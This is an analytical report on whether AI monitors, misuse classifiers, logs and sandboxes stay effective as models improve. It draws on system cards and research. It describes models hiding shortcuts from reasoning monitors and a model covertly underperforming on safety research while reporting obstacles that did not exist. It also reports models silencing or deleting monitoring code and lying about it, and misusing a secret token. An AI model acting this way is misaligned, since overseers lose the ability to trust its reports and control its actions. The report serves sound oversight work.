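The judge's own skill seemed to matter more than its lead over the model. A judge six times the size of its model failed 3.5 times sooner than a larger judge that was only five times the size of its model, which is the opposite of what a simple gap theory predicts. But with only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations. The judge was at least as large as the model in nearly all of them, so the experiment provides little evidence about a checker that is clearly weaker than the model it checks. The results are still a good reason for the firm not to train the agent on verdicts from its own classifier.

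*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), however, found that a bigger judge or a more varied set of judges doesn't restore reliable supervision when checking an answer is harder than producing a plausible one. It recommends making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review. That works only if the judge can do the task, and a firm that relies on a weaker classifier may not have such a judge.

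*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a stronger checker helped on trivia questions but made no clear difference on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On the exam, the best checkers were the same size as the model but from a different family. For some work, the firm could therefore gain as much by buying its classifier from a different developer as by buying a bigger one.

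The more serious drawback of upgrading the classifier is that it becomes harder to trust. A model too weak to plan an elaborate deception is unlikely to be carrying one out, but a stronger model doesn't offer that reassurance. If the firm uses the newest model to check the newest agent, and both come from the same developer, a flaw in that developer's training could affect both. The classifier might then pass the changes it should block, and the firm would see its clean record as a sign of safety.

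The firm could use its old classifier to vet the new one, but this is nested oversight, in which errors accumulate. If each handover has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that five in a row all go well is 77%. If one fails, the firm might never find out which.

It may be better to keep a weak classifier and give it more help, for example through debate, in which two strong models argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. The evidence for debate is mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit on tasks with verifiable answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a deliberately weakened judge gained more than a normal one from extra rounds of argument, though it remained much easier to mislead. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the benefit in people but not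 in weak AI judges, which weakens the case for debate in products with no human involved.

Zhou and colleagues had more success by giving the classifier easier questions. Their system splits a rule into small facts, has a model read each fact from the record, and uses a conventional program for the logic. In one example, an agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March. The model only reads the two dates, and the program detects the conflict. A 7-billion-parameter judge using this method stayed above 90% accuracy on agents ten times its size. Most of the remaining errors came from the model, either in splitting up the rule or in reading the facts.

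The software firm could copy the idea by asking whether a change opens a network connection or reads the file containing the secret key. Small questions like these work for rules that someone can state in advance. They are less useful for the vaguer question of whether a change is malicious, which is what most buyers want a classifier to answer.

### Classifiers against misuse

A classifier against misuse has to stop users, not the contained model, which isn't trying to get past it and may even refuse the request by itself. Users can rephrase a request as often as the service allows and share whatever works. A more capable contained model doesn't automatically make them cleverer, but it makes each request the classifier misses more harmful.

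According to Anthropic, the classifiers that screen requests to Claude Fable 5 for hacking sort them into four groups, from clearly criminal work such as ransomware to ordinary work such as debugging. They also block some requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and says it also chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking. Fable 5.1's safeguards still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, though they are more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Legitimate users had more harmless requests blocked as the models became more capable, and work on the classifiers then reversed part of that increase.

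The boundary also depends on what other companies sell. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that no other widely available model could find, but is willing to let it find the rest because defenders need that help. Anthropic's draft scale for rating classifier bypasses follows the same logic. Its example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

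No classifier of this kind can be perfect. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that for any finite set of guardrails some prompt will defeat them. The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt. In practice, Vassilev aims to make the search require more resources than attackers have, so the useful measure of a classifier is the effort needed to defeat it.

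That effort varies widely. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a reusable way past the safeguards at under $300 for each of two leading models and above $14,200 for two others, where the search never succeeded. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, used only publicly documented techniques, so a determined expert might do better on the latter two. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's specialists needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot.

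These differences probably reflect how much effort developers made, as they do in AISI's trends report. In *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team, which tests models by attacking them, gives investment in separate classifiers as one example of that effort. Protection also varies within a single product. AISI has often found a model's safeguards much easier to get past on other harmful subjects than on biological weapons, where developers have concentrated their work. A buyer should therefore ask for results on the kind of misuse it is worried about.

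A company buying a containment product should ask which part of the product produced its safety results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get hacking help in its tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement came from training the model to refuse, so a company that puts the same classifier around a different model won't get it.

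## Monitors that read actions and written reasoning

Suppose the coding agent opens the file containing the secret key while fixing a failing test. A behavioural monitor can use three kinds of evidence to work out why. The agent's tool calls, which are its requests to run a command or open a file, show what it did before and after. System logs contain records of the same events made by the operating system and the firm's other software. In its written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, the agent may have said that the test needs the key, or that the key would get it around a blocked download.

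OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. OpenAI expects actions alone to reveal many severe kinds of misbehaviour, such as highly destructive acts. Actions alone are much less useful for detecting sandbagging, which can look just like an honest failure.

A monitor's value therefore depends on what it can see as well as on its skill, which the Elo games in the previous section mainly measured. If the agent writes nothing before opening the file, a strong monitor has no more reasoning to read than a weak one. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further sources of error. A monitor may fail to predict the agent's action from its reasoning, or it may predict the action correctly but misjudge whether it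 breaks a rule. A better monitor can reduce both errors.

Buyers may not get the model's reasoning. Even Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI before release, had no access to the reasoning of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless its contract guarantees access to the reasoning, the software firm should assume that another vendor's monitor will read only actions.

### Whether hard tasks force a model to reason in writing

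The main argument for monitoring written reasoning is that models can't do hard tasks without it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces. If a task needs more sequential steps than that allows, the model has to spread the work over many words and store intermediate results in the text. An attack that requires long planning should therefore leave some of the plan in writing. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models struggle to evade monitors when a task requires written reasoning.

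*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested part of this argument on 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Each problem began with four letters in four numbered boxes and listed a series of swaps. The model wrote the arrangement after every swap and then gave the final one. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. The model was relying on the text if its final answer matched the altered arrangement, and had kept track some other way if its answer matched the original.

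In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models followed the altered step 16–18% of the time and the largest 97–100%. A model too weak to track the letters can't follow an alteration either, so Xin separately analyzed the problems where the model had been correct up to the altered step, and reliance still rose with size. When the models had to answer without writing steps, the capable models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

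That is encouraging for reasoning monitors, but it comes from one puzzle and fairly small models, and Xin switched off the mode in which the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. The share of two-swap problems that Qwen3 models solved without writing out their steps also rose from 9% to 58% as the models got larger. Larger models can do more steps without writing them down, so a problem has to be harder before they need to write.

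OpenAI found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. AISI's tests suggested that the length of task it could complete this way, measured by the time a person would need, had grown roughly tenfold. The AI newsletter thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Google's model of that name can often defeat monitors of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so still hurts its performance on hard tasks.

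### Monitorability and capability

Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect something about a model's behaviour from the record it is given. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked it while training two small models (1.5 and 4 billion parameters) on maths, code, science and following instructions. In most of their tests, they planted a hint in the question and had a monitor judge from the model's reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers the monitor flagged by the share of uninfluenced answers it did not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of influenced answers and 10% of uninfluenced ones scores 0.72, while one that flags every answer scores zero.

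The models' task performance rose in most training runs, but monitorability often didn't. On maths, the two rose together in the smaller model and moved in opposite directions in the larger one. The choice of training data mattered more. When Xiong and colleagues took models trained on the other subjects and trained them further on instruction-following problems, the best monitorability score rose from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model and from 0.54 to 0.64 for the larger. The smaller model's average monitorability score was 0.21 after training on hard maths problems, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones.

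These results don't contradict Xin's, because an answer can depend on the written steps without those steps revealing what a monitor is looking for. Anwar and colleagues prove a general version of this point. But Xiong and colleagues also found lower monitorability on harder test problems, which complicates the argument that difficulty forces models to write out their reasoning. The likely explanation is that using a hint takes almost no reasoning, however hard the problem is, so monitorability depends on the difficulty of the misbehaviour rather than that of the assigned task. For example, an agent can paste the secret key into a message in one step during a week-long programming job. A reasoning monitor should therefore be better at catching elaborate plots than simple ones.

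Tests with planted hints can also overstate how much a monitor catches. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may have given the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 50 of 100 runs with the hint and 20 of 100 without it, so that the hint caused 30 of the 50. The monitor flags 25 of the 50. If all 25 flags fall on answers the hint caused, the monitor caught 83% of those answers. If 20 of the flags fall on answers the model would have given without the hint, it caught only 17%. A common scoring method reports the higher figure. In one of the paper's experiments, the upper estimate rose by 12 points after training while the lower one fell by 6, so a vendor could describe the same result as progress or as decline.

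### Declines that come from training

A developer can weaken its own monitor through training. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its cheating instead of stopping. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a case where this happened by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning, and it did more to stop the model writing about shortcuts than to stop it taking them. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like better behaviour to anyone reading the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

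This decline has little to do with capability, and developers can avoid it by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Google cites the decline as an example of why it follows that rule. But Anwar and colleagues found that reasoning can become misleading even when training puts no pressure on it, so the rule isn't complete protection. Developers can also train models whose reasoning is generally easier to monitor, as Anwar's and Fu's groups both did, although both groups used models much smaller than the leading ones.

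OpenAI's November 2026 report on covert underperformance, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, is harder to classify. While using Astra for safety research, OpenAI's researchers had noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. To test this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, one presented as safety research and the other as work to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

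In most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag them. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account, reports that leaving out open refusals in the paired test reduced the gap from 6 points to 5. Also leaving out runs whose reasoning showed a decision to hold back reduced it only to 4.7. The gap fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. The reasoning did contain a clue, but a monitor that flagged every passing doubt would produce many false alarms.

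Training is the more likely cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, when a model practises tasks and receives rewards. One of the automated graders used in that stage rated quietly withholding effort above both open refusal and full effort. OpenAI could not establish that this grader was responsible, and found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research. OpenAI doesn't yet understand the cause, but a developer that did could probably avoid the problem.

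OpenAI found the gap by comparing many matched runs. A single run revealed little, because any one failure could have been genuine. Other firms could use the same method. The software firm, for example, could give its agent the same programming work under two different descriptions and compare how much the agent finishes.

### Declines that come from capability

Astra's results are the best evidence that reasoning monitors become less effective as models improve. OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same tests with the same monitor. When the monitor read only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra at most reasoning lengths. It also did worse on Astra when it read everything. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that left out the evidence, including more cases where Astra wrote little or no reasoning.

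Astra can also control its written reasoning. In another test, OpenAI told models to solve a problem while obeying a rule about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed only 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 just 1.7%. A model that can follow such rules on request could presumably follow a rule of its own. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside text about something else, which should limit evasion to tasks that need little reasoning.

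OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly grade Astra's reasoning in any significant way, so a penalty on what Astra wrote is an unlikely explanation. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to work without writing. OpenAI also largely rules out the model's design as a cause. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, doubts this because Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more internal computation before producing a word. If the doubt is justified, part of the decline comes from a design choice that OpenAI could have made differently. On the present evidence, growing capability is the most likely main cause, but two models from one developer are too few to be sure.

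An operator can recover some of the lost visibility by having Astra reason at greater length, which largely closed the gap between the two models on several of OpenAI's tests. Longer reasoning may therefore make the agent easier to monitor as well as better at its job. The gap did not close on a test of destructive actions, which the software firm would especially want to catch.

The trend continued in the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, according to system card results reported in thezvi's newsletter, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newsletter also reports that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, so its prediction that monitoring of reasoning has, or will soon have, little value where it matters goes somewhat beyond the evidence. OpenAI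 researcher Tomek Korbak told the news site Transformer that monitorability "has no good substitute now".

OpenAI's sabotage tests show more exactly what still works. OpenAI told the models to do an ordinary coding job and secretly carry out a second task, such as disabling monitoring, inside a copy of its own systems. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting past a monitor that read only the reasoning. It almost never got past a monitor that read everything and that OpenAI had tuned to these tests with little concern for false alarms. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice has to rank its alarms, and Astra sometimes avoided the top rank, which summons the security team. A monitor can therefore detect an attack but fail to stop it because the alarm is waiting in a queue.

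### Why security logs decline differently

The operating system writes the system log, so the log records the agent opening the file with the secret key even if the agent's written reasoning never mentions it. A model that learns to reason without writing down its thoughts makes a reasoning monitor less effective, but doesn't remove anything from the log.

OpenAI's results fit this distinction. Scores for monitoring reasoning fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, while scores for monitoring actions alone rose. The rise is weaker evidence than it looks. In one test, Astra scored better because it hid leaked figures less skilfully than its predecessor. In two others, the difference came mainly from the monitor misreading GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra became clearly more open on only two sets of questions about what had influenced its answers. In addition, the monitor was a language model, whereas many log alarms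 use fixed rules. Still, the results suggest that monitoring actions need not become harder when monitoring reasoning does.

Logs record what happened but rarely why, and a capable agent can cause harm through events that look routine. In a simulation based on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token and used it, without permission, to read messages as that service. The messaging system's log would probably have shown only an ordinary event, the service reading messages. Only a record of the agent extracting the token would have revealed the problem. For the software firm, a simple alarm that triggers whenever the agent touches the key file could be more useful than a clever analysis of what happens afterwards.

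An agent may also interfere with the records. Ekonomist's *OpenAI testlerinde şok davranış*, a Turkish news report, describes two internal OpenAI tests. In one, GPT-6.1 Sol silenced a monitoring system that it judged to be sending too many alerts. In the other, GPT-6 Astra deleted the monitoring code from a software project it was copying, then denied it. OpenAI attributed both incidents to the models treating monitoring as an obstacle to finishing the job, not to malice. Sending logs straight to a machine that the agent can't alter would protect the logs already there but wouldn't stop the agent from switching off whatever produces new ones.

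A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is likely to become less effective gradually, as the reasoning gets shorter and less informative. An operator can measure this decline by tracking how often the reasoning is nearly empty. A rule that checks logged actions may work equally well against several generations of models, then fail completely when one finds a route the log doesn't cover. The operator can look for such gaps by carrying out forbidden but harmless actions and checking that each one appears in the log and raises an alarm.

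### What a buyer should ask for

Buyers should ask which runs the monitor covers and what information it gets from each. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use, whether the user is a staff member or a customer, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. A cheaper product may check only a sample. It may also judge each action separately, which works poorly for agents that run for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

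The delay before the agent stops matters more than the delay before an alert, which is the figure vendors like to quote. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives both figures for an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. The monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 90 actions before such an alert and about 900 more before the stop. If a single action could leak the secret key, even an instant alert comes too late, and the firm needs a product that holds the action until a check is complete.

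Someone must also have the authority to stop a run at any hour. OpenAI's internal system summons staff who can halt the work. Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that the company has told members of Congress it is developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The software firm could use clear rules to stop the agent automatically, for example when the secret key appears in outgoing traffic, and leave ambiguous alarms to a person with a fixed time to respond. If nobody responds in time, the agent should pause.

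Finally, a buyer should ask for results on at least three successive models, using the same monitor and tasks. The vendor should give separate catch rates and false-alarm rates for reasoning alone, actions alone and both together, at the amount of reasoning the buyer intends to pay for. A falling number of alerts can't replace these rates. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra drew 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73. Astra probably did behave better, but monitors also see less of its thinking, which could lower the count too. Testers can separate the two explanations by planting known violations in the record and counting how many the monitor catches.

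## How fast AI finds software flaws and whether patching keeps up

The software firm's sandbox, firewall and package server work only as long as nobody finds an exploitable flaw in their code, or the firm patches each flaw before anyone exploits it. How quickly they lose effectiveness therefore depends on how fast models find flaws and how fast fixes reach the affected machines.

### From a mistake to an installed fix

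Suppose a volunteer makes a mistake in an open-source library that the package server uses, and it goes unnoticed for years. A well-meaning researcher who finds it will report it privately to the project's maintainers, who check the report and write a fix, or patch. The flaw often gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the main public catalogue of known flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the researcher by convention publishes the details after 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Distributors build the patch into the versions they ship, and the software firm then tests and installs the new version. Until it does, attackers can still use the flaw, and they can read the patch to see where it is.

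Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the open-source flaws its Claude models have found. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, many of them without that review. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or 12%. The true number of patched flaws is probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The flaws Anthropic has made public include one in runc, which starts containers, and one in Firecracker, which runs lightweight VMs. Agent sandboxes often depend on such software.

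A fix can also fail to reach users because it exists in a project's main code but not in a released version, a problem Bressers (2026) discusses in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. These missing fixes used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find, which presumably helps attackers as well as defenders. Patching also takes more work when several packages contain copies of the same flawed code. A single flaw in the image library ImageMagick can spread to 18 or more packages, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by the security firm Tuskira that companies take three to five months to have a fix in place after a flaw is privately reported.

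### Where AI saves time

AI has made the attacker's first step, finding a flaw, much faster. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes an automated system built by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In two months it read the code of 3,915 open-source projects and found 14,090 flaws, only 85 of which matched existing records. Only 8% of the flaws were of the kinds that are easily caught by fuzzers, older tools that feed a program malformed input until it crashes. Many of the others were permission errors, where a program checks who is asking but not whether that person may do what they ask. An error like that in the software firm's key store could expose the keys it is meant to protect.

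The second step is to turn the flaw into an exploit, a working attack. This takes much less skill once a patch is public, because comparing the old and new versions narrows the search to a few lines, so an attacker may not need the best model. Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched is also less useful than it was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw that maintainers are still trying to keep secret.

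Defenders can run the same searches, and those who own the code benefit most because they can fix what they find. Mozilla searched its Firefox browser with Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws in one release. Anthropic reports that companies used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers.

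Open-source projects often don't have enough people to keep up. At OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, reports and enquiries rose from about nine a month to as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Only 43 of just over 400 reports in a year led to a CVE, but the team had to read and answer the rest too. AI can also write patches, but about half of them don't work, according to a study that co-author Keith Hoodlet discusses in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026).

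Companies commonly spend two to six weeks testing an update to an ordinary software package, because even a correct patch can break something else. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others, as a sign that the rush to patch is breaking things. Attackers don't have to worry about breaking things, so AI has sped up most of their work but only part of the defenders'.

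### How long a hacking task models can complete

AISI measures a model's hacking ability by its "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Each task asks the model to find and exploit a weakness in some system, and its length is AISI's estimate of how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes of expert time. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare them over time.

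In February 2026, AISI revised its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, which raised the yearly growth factor from 2.8 to 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat both trends, but AISI couldn't say by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six of those tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them.

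AISI's more recent *More compute, more capability* found an even faster trend. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. The Decoder gives the doubling times as 40–50 days with the larger budget and 67–91 days with the smaller one. The larger budget also raised the best models' estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

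The hypothetical sandbox in Section 2, which would hold for three doublings, would last about 14 months at the February rate, seven to nine months at 67–91 days per doubling, and four or five months at 40–50 days per doubling.

Those lifetimes are rough, because the fastest estimates depend on a few recent models and AISI used actual expert times for only a little over a third of its tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a slower independent estimate from Lyptus Research, a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, but the strongest models the article mentions came before Mythos Preview. Scores may also overstate what models can do, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

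### GPT-6 Astra against real software

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody had planted a flaw or prepared a route to the goal. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

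The difficulty ratings are predictions, and not very accurate ones. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. This makes it hard to tell from the zeros in the last row how far Astra is from solving an elite challenge.

Astra also found and used several zero-days that Sol had missed. One, in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access to the server run commands on it. Another let Astra run its own code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for that test. With the sandbox on, as it would be on an ordinary computer, a complete attack would have needed a second flaw.

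Tests like these leave out much of what an attacker faces. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks, has no active defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and was built with a route to the goal. Irregular tested evasion in a separate set of small challenges, where Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra's gains in breaking into systems may therefore not extend to avoiding detection, which would help monitoring products stay effective.

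The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the security company XBOW found access to a running system often mattered more than access to its code, because many flaws come from settings or from how separate parts interact. Tests on source code alone can miss these flaws. The software firm's combination of sandbox, gateway and package server could have one even if each product is sound.

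The tests can also understate what models can do. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, but Astra broke into AISI's hardened Zero Energy network.

### Flaws found, exploited and fixed in 2026

By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). In June, an industry forecast had put the 2026 total at about 66,000. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to people searching with AI. Some of it also comes from better record-keeping and the growing amount of software. VulnCheck credits only 442 of the CVEs to Anthropic, so the search is spread across many companies and researchers.

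A flaw does harm only when someone exploits it, and by mid-2026 attackers had exploited few of the new ones. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) traced 1,061 flaws found with AI and could confirm attacks on only 14 (1.3%). That is close to the rate for all flaws, and he concluded that the warnings were stronger than the evidence supported. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) also reported in July that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no increase.

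That reassurance now looks out of date. VulnCheck says the exploited share is still about 1.4%, but the total is growing fast, so the number of exploited flaws is growing too. VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws in the first half of the year. By mid-November the figure for the year was 1,363, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Unless VulnCheck changed how it counts, it added the other 868 in the four and a half months after June, at more than twice the earlier monthly rate.

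Attackers are also getting faster. The table adds figures from two other security companies, Recorded Future (quoted by Business Standard) and Rapid7 (from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck: median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
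| Rapid7: median time from publication to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws | 8.5 days | 5 days (2025) |
| Recorded Future: average time attackers took to exploit a flaw | 72 hours (2025) | 24 hours (2026) |

The companies use different methods, so their rows aren't comparable, but all three measures fell by about a third or more.

Organisations became slower to install patches over roughly the same period. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's report on Verizon's annual study of security breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations. Organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which comes from a company that supplied some of the data, attributes the delay to workload, not lack of effort.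 Organisations closed more flaws than ever, but the number of affected installations had grown 7.7 times in four years. These figures describe 2025, before this year's surge of AI-found flaws, so the situation may well be worse now.

Defenders can't count on the five weeks between the median time to patch (43 days) and the median time to exploitation (80 days), because an attacker can choose the fastest exploit and the victim slowest to patch. In the first half of 2026, attackers had already used 23% of exploited flaws by the day the CVE came out, when many firms had no patch to install. In Abbasi's data, 35% of affected installations were still vulnerable four weeks after the flaw entered the US catalogue.

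### Whether the supply of flaws will run out

Optimists argue that any given program contains a finite number of flaws, and that defenders can find them first if they get the best models before attackers do. Google's July figures are the best example. Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome browser update, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier, and had found 401 of the 433 itself. There are also signs that researchers searching some programs are starting to find the same flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained in May about duplicate reports from researchers using the same AI tools. In November he saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked.

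The overlap between two searches can indicate how many flaws remain. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. If each search finds 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the estimated total is about 200, of which about 50 are still unknown. If only 2 are the same, the estimate rises to about 5,000. But searches with the same AI tool aren't independent and tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low.

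A stronger model can also find flaws that an earlier search missed. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Repeated duplicate reports may therefore mean only that the current model has found most of what it can. People also introduce new flaws as they write new code. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) points out that AI assistants produce quick, disposable applications whose flaws often never reach a public catalogue.

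Pessimists have a stronger argument about distributing fixes, because finding a flaw first helps only if the fix reaches the affected systems. Tuskira found that maintainers typically acknowledged a report from Anthropic's spring search within about five hours. But the search uncovered about 25 verified flaws a day, while maintainers visibly repaired only one or two a day. Some products will never get a fix, and Clubic describes one, a supermarket refrigeration controller whose maker stopped issuing patches in March. VulnCheck later published 14 flaws in it and detected the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in a public database.

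On the present evidence, each side is right about different software. Companies like Google that own their code, have security staff and can send updates straight to users are probably getting ahead of attackers. Volunteer projects and firms that run many outside components are falling behind. A containment product can belong to both groups, for example if a well-staffed vendor builds it on open-source parts. The software firm should ask how long a fix in one of those parts takes to reach its own machines, which can't be worked out from the number of flaws the vendor has found.

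### How much time the open-model lag buys

Defenders' head start lasts until similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks.

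The lag varies with the task. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which was released in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They asked it and the best closed models to write exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser component. The closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 did finish The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The best closed models finish it six or seven times in ten.

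Patching could take up all the time defenders have before an open model matches a new closed one. Open models reach similar ability four to seven months after a closed model comes out, and by Tuskira's figures, a fix takes three to five months to reach companies. If a defender finds a flaw on the closed model's release day, the fix could arrive anywhere from four months before the open model to a month after it. Work on most flaws will start later than that, since most of Anthropic's candidate flaws are still awaiting review.

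The lag matters most for protection against thieves and other outsiders. It gives the software firm no extra time against its own agent, which may run on the newest closed model from the day of its release. The agent might not need a zero-day if the firm hasn't installed an available patch for a flaw in the sandbox. The firm should install outstanding fixes to the sandbox and package server before moving the agent to a stronger model.

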